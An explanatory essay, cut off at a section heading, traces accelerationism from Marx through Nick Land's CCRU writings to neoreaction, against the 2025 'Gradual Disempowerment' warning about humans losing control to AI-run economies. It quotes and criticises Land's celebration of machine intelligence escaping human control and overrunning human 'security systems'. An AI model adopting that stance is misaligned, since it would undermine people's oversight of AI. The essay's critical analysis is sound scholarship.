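# Accelerationism and Gradual Disempowerment: Opposite Judgments on Capital Escaping Human Control

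## Background: the idea that capital acts on its own

People run an economy to get food, housing, medicine and something left over. Since the nineteenth century, some writers have suspected that an economy can instead come to grow for the sake of growth, with people serving only as parts of it. If they are right, machines might one day replace people in that role.

Two groups of writers have taken that prospect seriously and judged it in opposite ways. In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land and others at the University of Warwick described capitalism as an artificial intelligence putting itself together out of human society, and they welcomed it. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues warned that people could gradually lose control of economies, states and cultures as AI takes over human work, which they regarded as a catastrophe. Since at least the 1970s, writers who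 agree that an economy can come to run for itself have disagreed about whether that would be bad.

Capital is wealth that someone invests to produce more wealth. A baker who spends the year's profit on a holiday has consumed it, but one who buys a second oven has turned it into capital and may earn enough the next year to buy a third.

Feedback occurs when the result of a process acts back on the process. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, it picks up the loudspeaker's sound, which is amplified and picked up again, and within a second the loudspeaker howls. Engineers call this positive feedback because the effect strengthens its own cause. A thermostat uses negative feedback to correct deviations and keep a room's temperature steady. The baker's ovens also form a positive feedback loop, but a weak one, because a town eats only so much bread.

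Alignment is the degree to which a system does what people want. AI researchers mostly apply the word to software, but it fits institutions too. A call center that pays its staff by the number of calls they finish will get many short calls that leave customers' problems unsolved, even though nobody there wants that result.

### Marx and the machine

Karl Marx had part of the idea by 1844, when he wrote in the *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts* that the product of labor confronts the worker as "something alien, as a power independent of the producer". In 1858 he applied the thought to the factory in notebooks he never published. Soviet scholars published them in German in 1939–41 as the *Grundrisse*, and an English translation followed in 1973.

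*The Fragment on Machines*, the pages of Marx that later readers seized on, starts from the difference between a tool and a machine. A hand tool passes the worker's activity on to the material, and how well it works depends on the worker's skill. In an automatic system of machinery, Marx argues, the machine has the skill and the strength, while the worker watches over it and guards against interruptions. Workers become the "conscious linkages" of an automaton. The science that makes it run is not in their minds, and acts on them through the machine as "an alien power".

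Marx argues that for capital "value alone is the end in itself", and useful products are only a condition of making money. Under mass production, what a factory makes therefore no longer depends on what its workers need. Owners install machines so that workers can produce the equivalent of their own keep in fewer hours and spend more of the day producing for the owner. The system as a whole tends to reduce this necessary labor as far as possible, and workers whom capital does not need appear superfluous.

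Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian put these pages at the front of their anthology *#Accelerate* (2014) and call them "perhaps his most openly accelerationist writing". That description fits about half of them. Marx also insists that machinery has this power over people only because they meet it as wage-workers. He argues that machines would still be useful if they stopped being capital, just as gold would be if it stopped being money, so it does not follow that capitalism is the best or the last arrangement for using them. He even expects capital to undermine itself, because by cutting human toil to a minimum it unintentionally creates the condition for labor's emancipation.

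Marx is also scathing about the Earl of Lauderdale, a Scottish economist who held that machinery creates value independently of labor. Marx argues that a machine adds value only because labor went into making it, and that it yields a surplus only by increasing what living workers produce. On this view, capital can rule its workers and dismiss many of them, but it cannot do without them. The later idea of an economy with no human workers therefore needs a different theory of where value comes from, or has to do without one.

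Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, from the early 1870s, includes a "Book of the Machines". Mackay and Avanessian draw from it the question of whether humans might turn out to be merely the pollinators of a future machine civilization.

### Withdraw or accelerate

The Warwick writers' second source was *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), which the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and psychoanalyst Félix Guattari wrote after the failed uprising of May 1968. The book attacks psychoanalysis for confining desire to the family. Its theory of capitalism begins with older societies, which kept everyday goods, prestige goods, and marriage and children in separate circuits, each with its own rules. Deleuze and Guattari call these rules codes. Capitalism dissolves them because money makes everything exchangeable with everything else. It also loosens people, goods and customs from their fixed places and roles, a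 process they call deterritorialization. One example is a farmhand who leaves the land his family has always worked and sells his hours to whichever factory pays best.

Capitalism replaces the codes with what Deleuze and Guattari call an axiomatic, a set of abstract rules about money and profit that can always be extended. If unions disrupt production, capitalism adds a rule to accommodate them, and profit continues to flow alongside wages much as before. Deleuze and Guattari therefore did not expect capitalism to collapse under its own contradictions, so they had to ask what a revolutionary should do instead of waiting for that collapse.

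Deleuze and Guattari considered two answers. One was to withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin was advising Third World countries to do, which they saw as a curious revival of fascist economics. The other was to go further into the movement of the market and "accelerate the process", a phrase they credited to Nietzsche, adding that "we haven't seen anything yet". Accelerationism grew out of this one paragraph, which is mostly questions and includes a "perhaps".

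The interpretation depends on which process Deleuze and Guattari meant. A few pages later they warn that it would be a serious error to identify the flows that capitalism releases with the free flow of desire, which they call schizophrenia. By this they mean a process, and they see the patient in the asylum as someone in whom society has arrested it. In their account, capitalism binds the flows even as it releases them: "It axiomatizes with one hand what it decodes with the other." It survives only by holding back its own deepest tendency, which would destroy it if it ever ran free.

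The advice to accelerate was therefore advice on how to escape capitalism. Benjamin Noys reads it the same way in *Malign Velocities* (2014), a critical history of the subject, where he says the aim was to bring on capitalism's meltdown, not to reinforce it. The political theorist Alex Williams pointed out in *Escape Velocities*, a 2013 essay for e-flux, that Land kept the advice but dropped most of the caution.

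*Anti-Oedipus* also departs from Marx on the point over which he had criticized Lauderdale, whether machines can themselves be a source of surplus value. Deleuze and Guattari argue that science and technology under capitalism yield a "machinic surplus value", which adds to the surplus from human work and makes up for that surplus's relative decline. They do not go on to imagine an economy without workers, but if machines are a source of surplus in their own right, Marx's reason for thinking such an economy impossible no longer holds.

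Jean-François Lyotard's *Libidinal Economy* (1974) went further. It denied that any desire exists outside capitalism and claimed that the English poor who became factory workers had enjoyed the destruction of their bodies and villages. Noys writes that Lyotard lost most of his friends on the left because of it and later called it his "evil book".

In the same decade, the French communist Jacques Camatte argued that productive forces now exist for capital and no longer for humans, that capital has become independent of human will, and that the human being is a passive machine part with nothing left in it that could revolt. In the essay, which Mackay and Avanessian reprint and summarize, he drew the opposite conclusion to Lyotard's, that people should condemn everything capitalism has produced and "leave this world". His work went on to influence anarchists who reject industrial civilization.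 Mackay and Avanessian object that Camatte, having pronounced the human dead, still needs some surviving human essence to do the leaving. The objection is sound, but it applies only to his remedy and not to his diagnosis, which is close to the one Land would celebrate twenty years later.

### The unit at Warwick

The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, or CCRU, was a small collective of lecturers, graduate students and friends that formed at Warwick around 1995. Sadie Plant, a theorist of technology and feminism, led it at first, and Land became its center after she left the university in 1997. Its members included Mark Fisher, later a well-known critic on the left, and Steve Goodman, who makes music as Kode9. The music writer Kodwo Eshun was an associate. The university never seems to have been comfortable with the group, and according to the art magazine Spike, the official line is that the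 CCRU "does not, has not, and will never exist". The group had faded by about 2003.

Its members read Deleuze, Guattari and Lyotard alongside William Gibson's cyberpunk novels and the *Terminator* films, and they went to raves. They wrote texts in which theory and science fiction are hard to tell apart, and performed some of them with sound. Mackay and Avanessian observe that the group sided with the machines in the conflict with humans that films like *Terminator* depict.

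A former doctoral student of Land's describes the atmosphere in Prospect's *Nick Land* (2017). At a seminar, Land proposed looking at death from the point of view of the rats that carried the plague into Europe. An older professor asked how this might fit into human experience. Land answered that human experience deserved study about as much as that of sea slugs: "I don't see why it should receive any special priority." The student thinks that most of the group treated cybernetics as a fun way to praise the internet and write science fiction, and that only Land was serious about a world after humans. This is one student's memory, sharpened by dismay at Land's later politics. Still, it fits what members of the group did later. Fisher moved left, while Land went to Shanghai and reappeared in the 2010s among anti-democratic right-wing bloggers.

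### A critic's word

None of these people called themselves accelerationists at the time. The name came from Noys, an opponent, who came across the work of Land and the CCRU in the 1990s and first called it "Deleuzian Thatcherism".

Sources disagree about when he found the better one. The University of Chichester's *Accelerated Times?*, an account of his research by his own employer, dates the coinage to his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*, and so does David Cunningham's *A Marxist heresy?* (2015). The author of *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, a profile of Land on the site Kritik Bakis, opts for 2008. The earlier date is right. On 20 October 2008 Noys put up a blog post with the title *Accelerationism*, announcing "a term I've coined" and quoting his own definition of it. The book made it known to academics two years later. (He found out afterwards that the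 science-fiction writer Roger Zelazny had used the word in *Lord of Light*, a 1967 novel that Noys had read and forgotten.)

According to the profile, Noys also invented the word "accelerationism" to describe Land, but the post is evidence against this because it doesn't mention Land. Noys's examples are Bertolt Brecht, Roland Barthes and a recent book on computer networks, and he treats Lyotard's book as the central work of accelerationism. He was describing a left-wing strategy of radicalizing capitalism, on the reasoning that if capitalism produces the forces that dissolve it, then "the worse the better". He disliked this strategy and preferred Walter Benjamin's picture of revolution as the human race reaching for the emergency brake.

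In a 2013 manifesto, Williams and Nick Srnicek adopted the insult "accelerationism" as the name for a socialist program. They argued that capitalism now holds technology back, and that the left should take over its platforms of finance, production and logistics and use them for collective ends. Meanwhile, Land had become the reference point for a right-wing version that leaves capital in charge. Since 2022, effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement for building AI as fast as possible, has also used the name. In 2025, Noys reported in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* that hardly anyone in philosophical debate still claimed the position.

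White-supremacist terrorists also use the word "accelerationism" for attacks meant to destroy the existing order and create a white ethnostate. Vincent Lê notes in *The No-Human Future* that the head of Australia's security agency used the term in this sense when listing "accelerationists" among the country's threats in August 2024. Xenogothic's *This Great Society is Going Smash* (2020) estimates that the terrorists adopted the word only around 2017, about nine years after Noys applied it to a family of theories about markets and machines.

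### Main texts, 1972–2026

- 1972: Deleuze and Guattari, *Anti-Oedipus*
- 1974: Lyotard, *Libidinal Economy*
- 1992: Land, "Circuitries"
- 1994: Plant and Land, "Cyberpositive"; Land, "Meltdown", first a talk at Warwick
- 2010: Noys, *The Persistence of the Negative*
- 2011: Land, *Fanged Noumena*, his collected writings from 1987 to 2007
- 2013: Williams and Srnicek, "#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics"
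- 2014: Mackay and Avanessian, *#Accelerate*; Noys, *Malign Velocities*
- 2016: Scott Alexander, "Ascended Economy?"
- 2017: Land, *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*; Charles Stross, "Dude, You Broke the Future!", a talk on corporations as slow AI
- 2022: the first e/acc posts
- 2025: Kulveit and colleagues, "Gradual Disempowerment"; Lê, *Unknown Lands*, a study of Land
- 2026: Sigal Samuel, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, in Vox (May); Lê, *The no-human future*, in Aeon (June)

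## The 1990s case that capitalism is an artificial intelligence assembling itself

Land made the case in four short texts: "Circuitries", "Machinic Desire" (1993), "Meltdown" and, with Plant, "Cyberpositive". The publisher Urbanomic places all four in the years when accelerationism was still taking shape. They are hard going. Philosophy runs into computer jargon, film plots and drug slang, and Land seldom defines a word or stops to give a reason. No single text puts the argument in order, but together they contain one:

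1. Markets joined to technology form a runaway loop, and the stabilizing feedback that engineers and governments rely on cannot hold it.
2. Competition turns human activity into a wage cost, which businesses try to cut by using machines.
3. Owners are not in charge either, because an owner who stops maximizing profit loses ground to one who carries on.
4. Markets begin to produce intelligence, which speeds up the loop.
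5. Politics becomes the defense of human control against the loop, and it fails.

### Runaway markets

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics in the 1940s as the science of communication and control, building on wartime work on guiding weapons. He valued negative feedback and doubted that markets had enough of it. According to Holotopia's *Norbert Wiener*, the last chapter of his *Cybernetics* (1948) argues against free-market dogma. Hanappi and Hanappi-Egger (2001) note that he thought politics also had too few stabilizing processes.

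Plant and Land accepted this picture but reversed the judgment. In "Cyberpositive", which Mackay and Avanessian reprint, they describe Wiener's science as "a defence against the cyberpathology of markets" and side with the pathology. The music critic Simon Reynolds, quoted on the site Aphelis, says that the title is a twist on Wiener's terms and that the pair first presented the essay at a 1992 symposium on drug culture.

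That setting suited them because they model markets on addiction. Thirst works by negative feedback, since a drink ends it. Addiction works by positive feedback: "The more you do the more you want". Plant and Land claim that twentieth-century businesses learned how well addiction sells from Coca-Cola, which once contained cocaine, and that consumer markets have been spreading the mechanism ever since. In *Fanged Noumena*, his collected writings, Land extends the point to investors. He thinks greed is the wrong word for someone trying to double ten billion dollars, because they have no personal wants left for the money to satisfy.

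In "Circuitries", Land complains that engineers recognize only two kinds of feedback loop, one that stabilizes and one that runs away briefly and burns out, so they treat every runaway as a breakdown. The rest of the argument depends on a third kind he adds, the long-range runaway, which redesigns a system as it grows. For example, a chip company uses its computers to design faster chips, builds those chips into its next computers, and uses those to design the next chips. After ten rounds, it has a different kind of machine.

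Such loops exist in real economies. The economist W. Brian Arthur wrote in 1994 that in many parts of an economy, positive feedback magnifies small shifts and stabilizing forces seem not to operate (quoted in *on feedback iii*, 2020). For example, a video format that gets slightly ahead attracts more films, which attract more buyers, until its rival disappears. Land knew this economics and lists lock-in and increasing returns among the themes of "Meltdown".

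Arthur's conclusion counts against Land, though. An economy with increasing returns has many possible equilibria, rather than the single one that diminishing returns produce, and nothing guarantees that it will settle at the best one. A runaway loop can therefore be real without having a fixed destination, but Land writes as if every such loop led to machine intelligence.

### The "Turing Test" passage

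The middle of the argument is in three dense paragraphs that Land, in *Meltdown*, heads "The Turing Test". In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine able to pass for a person in written conversation should count as thinking. Land doesn't explain the heading, but the passage describes an economy that looks like a human institution only while it is immature. Here it is sentence by sentence:

| Land's words | In plain English |
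|---|---|
| "effacement of specific territorial features" | As money replaces other kinds of power, it matters less where anything happens, and business moves onto computer networks. |
| "a symptom of underdevelopment" | Capital still has human traits only because it is immature. Human habits are friction, and automation will gradually remove them. |
| "Man is something for it to overcome" | People are an obstacle that slows capital down. |
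| "human activity accounted as wage costs" | In a market, technology means whatever can stand in for a person on wages. |
| "dismantle the actuality of the proletariat" | Factory machines break up the working class as it exists, fuse workers with equipment and show that labor can take almost any form. |
| "extraction of tradable value from the body" | Employers measure what they get out of a worker as productivity, and the methods become subtler where worker and machine meet. |
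| "increasingly intricate functional sequences" | Jobs break down into ever smaller steps: first pedals and levers, then the timed production line, then artificial environments that capture a worker's slightest adjustment. |
| "guides the labour-process into immersion" | The market, steering itself, draws work entirely inside such environments. |
| "the axiomatic of neutral profit maximization" | Investors gain from all this only while they obey the rule of maximizing profit, so wealth serves human enjoyment less and less. |
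| "escaped nominal bourgeois control in the late nineteenth century" | The owning class lost even its official control of the system before 1900. Fascism and social democracy were both defensive reactions. |
| "population policing Medico-Military Complexes" | Governments in East and West became organizations for managing the health and security of their populations, and they protected their own trade. |
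| "irreversible crisis in the 1980s" | Those governments began to break down in the 1980s and will not recover. |

The line about man adapts Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, in which a prophet tells a crowd that man is something to be overcome. The prophet asks people to do this themselves, but in Land's version capital does it.

The claim about wages is the easiest of these to check and the best supported. A company that can buy a machine for less than it pays in wages has a reason to buy it. But this reasoning applies to one job at a time, and it doesn't show that people as a whole will have less work to do. *The Most Radical Philosopher* (Lê, 2022), a study of Plant's work, recounts that Plant herself noticed service jobs multiplying in the 1990s while machines were taking over factory work.

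In "CyberGothic", an essay from the same decade, Land concedes that even very complex technical systems remain in "parasitic dependence upon human social processes" as long as they cannot reproduce on their own. Capital will therefore outgrow its human traits only if machines one day build, repair and replace machines without people. In the 1994 passage, Land states this forecast as a fact.

The claim about owners is a matter of degree. In a trade with thin margins, an owner who spends the profits on banquets soon loses the business to a rival. But a monopolist can waste money for decades, and a founder with a controlling share can run a company as a hobby. In "Machinic Desire" Land adds that shares are now so widely and anonymously held that ownership means as little as the vote does. Researchers could test this claim about who decides what companies do. Land dates the owners' loss of control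 to the late nineteenth century without giving evidence.

His history of politics is the weakest part of his argument. Fascists and social democrats both regulated markets, but only the fascists abolished elections. The crisis of the 1980s wasn't irreversible, since most rich countries still have large welfare states.

### Intelligence as a product

"Meltdown" opens with a story in which markets "learn to manufacture intelligence" and politics tries to take control. The phrase has two meanings, which Land doesn't separate. The first is that a market is already intelligent in a sense, because prices coordinate millions of people without a planner. In "Machinic Desire" he calls markets the intelligence of the economic infrastructure, and argues that removing them to free the economy would be like removing a worker's brain to free the worker from false beliefs. The second is that businesses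 will build artificial intelligence and sell it. If they also use it to run and improve themselves, the AI they build will help them build better AI.

Land predicted well on the second idea. In the early 1990s many AI researchers still worked on expert systems, programs that follow rules written by people. The alternative, connectionism, uses networks of simple units that adjust the strength of their connections as they process examples. Land dismissed rule-based AI as caged and bet on the networks, which he thought would be explosive and unpredictable: "No one knows what to expect." Plant made the same bet a year later. The leading AI systems are now built on neural networks, and their makers often cannot predict what a new one will be able to do.

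His timeline for AI also looked much wilder in 1992 than it does now. In "Circuitries" he wrote that it "might still be a few decades" before artificial intelligence surpassed the biological kind, but that only the superstitious could think human dominance would last for centuries.

Land's claim that capital itself is an artificial intelligence is harder to support. Economists had described prices as a way of pooling scattered knowledge since the 1940s, but none of them concluded that the economy had goals of its own. Land's argument needs that conclusion, and he supports it by claiming that capital comes from the future.

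### The Human Security System

Land calls whatever stands in capital's way the Human Security System. It includes governments, police, families, schools, religious traditions and the habit of thinking of oneself as a single person with a fixed identity. "Machinic Desire" describes these as nested "pods", with the self inside the family and the family inside the state. All of them follow one law, that "the outside must pass by way of the inside", which means that anything new can enter only on terms that those inside have already set.

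Much of the imagery comes from science fiction. The "Turing cops" of "Meltdown" are from Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), in which a police force stops artificial intelligences from becoming too capable. "Machinic Desire" begins with the first scene of the film *Blade Runner* (1982). An investigator testing a suspected android asks about his mother, and Land sides with the android, who shoots the investigator.

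Plant and Land argue that the defense must fail because every improvement in security opens new routes for invaders faster than it closes old ones. Viruses infect intelligence agencies' computers, and officials who fight smuggling take bribes from smugglers. Plant and Land compare the war on drugs to an autoimmune disease because it pits a market economy against one of its own most vigorous markets.

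Some of this is fair. Security software, for instance, has often given intruders a new way in. But they offer no figures to support "faster", which is a claim about rates. They also falsely claim that postwar vaccination weakened people's immune systems. Defenses can sometimes eliminate a threat, as vaccination did with smallpox.

The name also implies a judgment about human control, because it groups an elected parliament with a secret police force and makes anyone who wants people to stay in charge a kind of guard. Land did not think politics could be anything better. He wrote in 1992, "Politics is the last great sentimental indulgence of mankind", a line that the blog post *Torpedo the Ark Goes k-punk* (2026) quotes.

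### An invasion from the future

In its best-known sentence, "Machinic Desire" says that what people see as the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself "entirely from its enemy's resources". In other words, the AI uses human workers, savings and wishes to build their replacement.

Read literally, this means that a later event causes earlier ones, as in the *Terminator* films, where machines send a killer back in time. Land encourages that reading in "Meltdown", where he writes of "the influence of the future upon its past" and insists that he means engineering, not prophecy. "Circuitries" calls psychiatric patients with schizophrenia prisoners of war from the future. This literal version is a myth, because no known physics would let a future economy act on the present one, and Land never says what anyone would observe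 if it did.

One word in "Meltdown" supports a more modest reading. Land says that capital's function and formation make up a "teleonomy", biologists' word for things that look made for a purpose although nobody made them. A hawk's eye seems designed for spotting mice because hawks that saw slightly better raised more young. Markets select for profit in a similar way. If each small step toward automation raises profits, companies that take it outgrow those that don't. To someone looking back from a fully automated economy, every step since the water mill would seem to have been leading there.

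People's expectations of the future also affect the present. A company that borrows against the next decade's sales is acting today on income it doesn't have yet. Mackay and Avanessian trace this idea to the French writers of the 1970s, who thought that capitalism uses credit to act on time itself. But "the future" here is a belief that people hold now, and every financial crash shows that such beliefs can be wrong.

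Land gives a biological parallel. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. In his account, pieces of DNA formed as helpers in that process, became better at copying than the clay, and eventually did without it. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought machines might now do the same to DNA-based life. In this sense, a newcomer can assemble itself from its predecessor's resources without a plan or a message from the future. Cairns-Smith's hypothesis is still unproven, so it illustrates Land's claim but does not add evidence for it.

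Land would not have accepted the modest reading. He says that neither mechanical nor purposive explanation works for the circuits he describes, but he does not say what a third kind would be. The modest reading also takes away the inevitability his tone depends on. Profit selects the steps, but what is profitable depends partly on wages, taxes and laws, so the same selection may lead somewhere else if those change.

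"Meltdown" gives dates only once. Land writes that modern history passes through thresholds in 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011, and the next line reads, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Each gap between the dates is half the one before, from 256 years down to one, so the series converges on 2012 and can never pass it. (Land calls this a logistic curve, but an ordinary logistic curve levels off, while these thresholds get closer together without limit.) He does not say what he was measuring, or what happened in most of those years. The series is a pattern of halvings imposed on the calendar, and 2012 has passed without bearing it out.

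Land's looser forecasts did better, though only in part. His 1994 line "Neo-China arrives from the future" shrewdly anticipated China's rise, but China grew rich under a strong state, and Land expected states to dissolve. Networks spread as he predicted, but Mackay and Avanessian point out that they did not free people from individual identity and instead brought Myspace and Facebook, where people work at maintaining a public self.

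### Fictions that make themselves real

The CCRU used the word "hyperstition", a blend of "hyper" and "superstition", for stories that help bring about what they describe. The word appears in the title of a 1999 issue of the group's journal, *Abstract Culture*. None of the four texts uses it, but they already work as stories of this kind, and "Meltdown" begins by saying that it is a story.

Some hyperstitions are ordinary, such as a rumor that a bank is failing, which comes true if enough people believe it and withdraw their money. Others start in fiction, as when Gibson invented the word "cyberspace" for his stories in the early 1980s and programmers who had read them set out to build something like it. "CyberGothic" claims more generally that science fiction is part of the economic infrastructure, along with markets and desire.

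The CCRU practiced what it described. Its hyperstition issue contains an interview with an invented professor. CCRU's *Abstract Culture* (2024) collects pieces from that issue, including both studies of African number systems and "leaks" from a hotel whose name comes from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.

Hyperstition helps explain an inconsistency in Land's position. At the end of "Circuitries" he says that anyone who thinks the process can be stopped is "even more stupid than we seem", yet in "Machinic Desire" he urges "ever more uninhibited marketization". Urging people toward an inevitable outcome seems pointless, but it makes more sense if the writing helps bring that outcome about, because readers who believe that machines will take over may build them.

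The drawback is that truth no longer matters much. Land writes in "Meltdown" that you would have to be insulated from an infection to judge it from outside, so "viral efficiency is the terminal criterion", meaning that a claim succeeds if it spreads. By that standard he can't be refuted, but readers have no reason to believe him. The technique also works only where the outcome depends on what people believe, so a story can raise money for a laboratory but cannot make its machines work.

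### Why Land welcomed it

Somebody could accept all five steps and still be appalled by the conclusion. Land's reasons for welcoming it come from his work as a philosopher, and most predate his interest in computers.

Land started from Immanuel Kant, whom Robin Mackay and Ray Brassier, the editors of *Fanged Noumena*, place at the core of his thought. Kant held that people never know things as they are in themselves, because the mind arranges whatever reaches it in its own forms, such as space, time and cause. In the collection's earliest essay, from the winter of 1988–89, Land compared this with the way rich countries trade. They need labor and materials from outside, but they take them in on their own terms and keep the people at a distance, as South Africa did under apartheid. In that essay he still looked to women to lead a revolution against the family and the nation, but by 1993 he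 looked to the market instead.

Land's Human Security System is Kant's model of the mind applied to a whole civilization, with the same rule about the outside and the inside. Land wanted contact with whatever lies beyond the limits of human experience, and he thought critical philosophy only maintained those limits while capital was breaking them down.

Land's other main source was the French writer Georges Bataille, whom he wrote about in *The Thirst for Annihilation*, the only book Land published as an academic. Bataille argued that living things take in more energy from the sun than they need to survive, and that sooner or later they must squander the rest. In his view, thrift, work and self-preservation only delay this waste. That idea fits awkwardly with Land's celebration of an economy that reinvests everything. Land recognized the difficulty in "Meltdown", where he notes that each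 part of the system encourages lavish spending while the system as a whole has to hold it back.

Land took the idea of the death drive from Sigmund Freud. In *Beyond the Pleasure Principle* (1920), Freud speculated that organisms tend to return to the lifeless state they came from, and that the instinct for self-preservation only makes sure that each gets there by its own route. Land's "Making It with Death" (1993) describes the drive as a tendency for tensions to run down, rather than a wish to die. It produces new things along the way without any effort, he writes, like "a river's search for the sea". "Machinic Desire" treats machines replacing people as an artificial version of this drive. On this view, an organism's will to live is secondary, so humanity's wish to continue carries no special weight.

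In "Making It with Death", Land also rejected Deleuze and Guattari's caution. *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980) had warned repeatedly against breaking down order too fast, citing National Socialism, which they saw as a state bent on its own destruction. Land replied that the Nazis had loved order, effort, obedience and the family, and hated everything that flows. "Nazism is morality itself", he wrote, so breaking down order could not lead to it. He was partly right about what the Nazis admired, but Deleuze and Guattari were worried about what the Nazi war machine did, and people who preach order can still destroy everything around them, including themselves.

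Land had only contempt for philosophers who put human beings at the center. He called their protest that capitalism treats people as things "a Cartesian howl" and asked how long "this infantilism" would go on. In "Circuitries", he wrote that human brains are to thinking what medieval villages were to engineering.

None of this shows that a world of machines would be better than a human one. Land's sources give him grounds to deny that human objections have special authority, but he offers excitement instead of a positive argument for machines. He wrote at more length about why intelligence might be worth wanting for its own sake only after 2008.

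### Plant's version

Plant agreed with much of this. In a 1993 essay that Lê quotes, she too expected "a post-human world" that human intentions no longer guide. But she disagreed about who had been in control until then. She argued that the "man" now losing control had never included everybody. Men had used both women and machines as means to their own ends, and had credited neither with a will or an identity of their own. She therefore expected women and machines to escape together.

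She supported this with documented history. In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote notes on Charles Babbage's planned computer that were three times as long as the article they accompanied and included what Plant counts as the first computer program. The Jacquard loom of 1804 moved control of the pattern from the weaver to the machine. Later, women typed, ran telegraphs and worked as "computers" when that was still a job title. Because men had given them the assistants' jobs, they were often the first to use the new machines.

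Her forecasts followed from the same idea. As machines replaced male muscle, the advantage would pass to people who were used to changing jobs and learning new skills, and in the 1990s those were mostly women. The internet would let anyone try out other identities or do without one. Lê stresses that the first forecast described insecure work without recommending it. Like Land's, her hope about identity was not borne out once people had Facebook pages.

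Feminist critics objected that Plant attributed all the change to technology and left women little to do but watch. Some also accused her of reviving old stereotypes about female nature. Lê defends her position, which he calls "a feminism without women". He argues that she wanted to free qualities that men had labeled feminine, such as adaptability and a fluid identity, wherever they appeared, and that she found them in machines even more than in women.

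That defense brings Plant closer to Land than her history does. If machines can embody the feminine without women, women's place in the future is no more secure than men's. But Plant began by asking who would gain when men lost control, and she could point to people who might, while Land identifies no such people in his four texts.

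## Accelerationism after 2008: Land's later theory and effective accelerationism

Plant had asked who would gain when men lost control. Land's later theory doesn't answer this question, but by 2023 a leading Silicon Valley investor was citing him in support of the claim that everybody would gain. By then, Land had dropped most of the film plots and drug slang and begun to describe capital in terms an economist could argue with.

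### Capital and its prices

Land set out the new version in "Teleoplexy", a short essay that Mackay and Avanessian printed in their 2014 anthology. He starts from Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, a late nineteenth-century Austrian economist who held that capital works by taking detours. A fisherman who spends a week knotting a net goes hungry that week but catches far more afterwards. He saves and makes a tool in a single act, because he gives up a week's catch to make the net. Land concludes that technology and economics are two sides of one "techonomic" process. "Acceleration is techonomic time," he writes, in a line that opens the commentary *Nick Land's Teleoplexia and Capital*. He means that capital speeds up whenever each round of saving buys equipment that makes the next round larger.

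Teleology is explanation by purpose, and Land coined "teleoplexy" for the way means and ends can trade places. A fisherman makes a net to catch fish, but if he then sells every fish to buy more nets, he is catching fish to get nets. Marx had already described this reversal when he wrote that for capital, value alone is the end in itself. Land adds the idea that price measures the reversal.

A company's share price reflects what investors think it will earn. If a chipmaker's shares double in price, it can raise twice as much money by selling the same number of new shares, then use that money to build the factory investors were betting on. Prices therefore show where capital is growing and also draw more of it there. In this sense capital measures and intensifies itself, and this explanation doesn't require anything in the future to act on the present.

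Land admits that the gauge is hard to read because the value of money changes, and asset prices include guesses about the future that also influence it. This admission is more candid than the unexplained list of dates in "Meltdown", but it weakens his case. Prices rise during a boom whether it is a bubble or a real acceleration, so price data alone can't show that capital is becoming more intelligent and not just more expensive. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a journal article on Land's idea of capital, raises another doubt by setting the climate crisis against his vision of a technological singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. An economy that runs on coal and oil could wreck its environment before reaching that point.

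### Destroying capitalism by having more of it

Land gave his most compact definition in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. He describes commerce and industry as exciting each other in a runaway loop whose only purpose is growth. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," he writes. With "temporary", he repeats his old forecast that machines will stop needing people, again without arguing for it.

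Land also claims that destroying capitalism and intensifying it are the same thing. He cites an 1848 speech in which Marx supported free trade because it breaks up old nations, pushes the conflict between workers and owners to an extreme and so "hastens the social revolution". Land shares Marx's support for free trade but leaves out the revolution. He reasons that capitalism already ruins its own trades and companies more thoroughly than any revolutionary could, so anyone who wants to destroy it should want more of it.

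"Destruction" in this argument can mean the ruin of companies or the end of capitalism. When digital cameras wiped out the market for film, Kodak lost most of its business and investors put their money elsewhere, but capitalism continued. Marx hoped for the end of wage labor, and no number of company failures brings that closer if new companies hire the workers.

Land rejects the left-wing manifesto of 2013 because of how he defines capital. He writes that anything that reliably speeds society up "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital", so nobody can accelerate toward socialism. He adds that people have run out of time to decide anyway. But by his definition, Soviet five-year plans were also capital for as long as they worked, so we learn nothing about markets from the claim that only capital accelerates history.

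### Neoreaction

By then Land was also writing about politics as part of neoreaction, a movement of right-wing bloggers in the early 2010s who regarded democracy as a failure. Its best-known figure, the programmer Curtis Yarvin, wrote as Mencius Moldbug and wanted states to operate like companies, with shareholders and a chief executive. The Awl's *The Darkness Before the Right* described Land as the movement's other main figure and in many ways more interesting than Yarvin. According to e-flux's *On the Recurrence of Neoreactionaries*, Land gave neoreaction a philosophical depth that its other writers couldn't.

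The magazine Compact, which interviewed Land in 2025, makes a good case that his position had hardly changed since the CCRU, despite appearances. In 1995 he told the Guardian that a "really big upheaval" was coming in 1996. The dotcom crash and then Facebook came instead, and he looked for someone to blame. He settled on the progressive left, or what Yarvin called "the Cathedral", meaning universities, the media and the civil service acting as one. In a 2013 post, Land defined the Cathedral as whatever it would take to prevent a "techno-commercial Singularity". He had earlier used the term "Human Security System" for everyone's habit of defending human control, and he now identified that defense with the progressive left.

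His remedy was exit, the political scientist Albert Hirschman's word for leaving an organization instead of trying to change it from inside. Land hoped the world would break up into small competing states. According to VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment*, he also predicted a "hyper-racism" in which an intelligent elite would leave everyone else behind. In March 2017 the New Centre for Research & Practice, an online school where he taught, ended its relationship with him over his Twitter posts about Muslims and immigrants.

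Neoreaction fits badly with the rest of Land's theory. If nobody can stop capital, there is no need to build a state more favorable to it or to fight the Cathedral.

### Acceleration without a program

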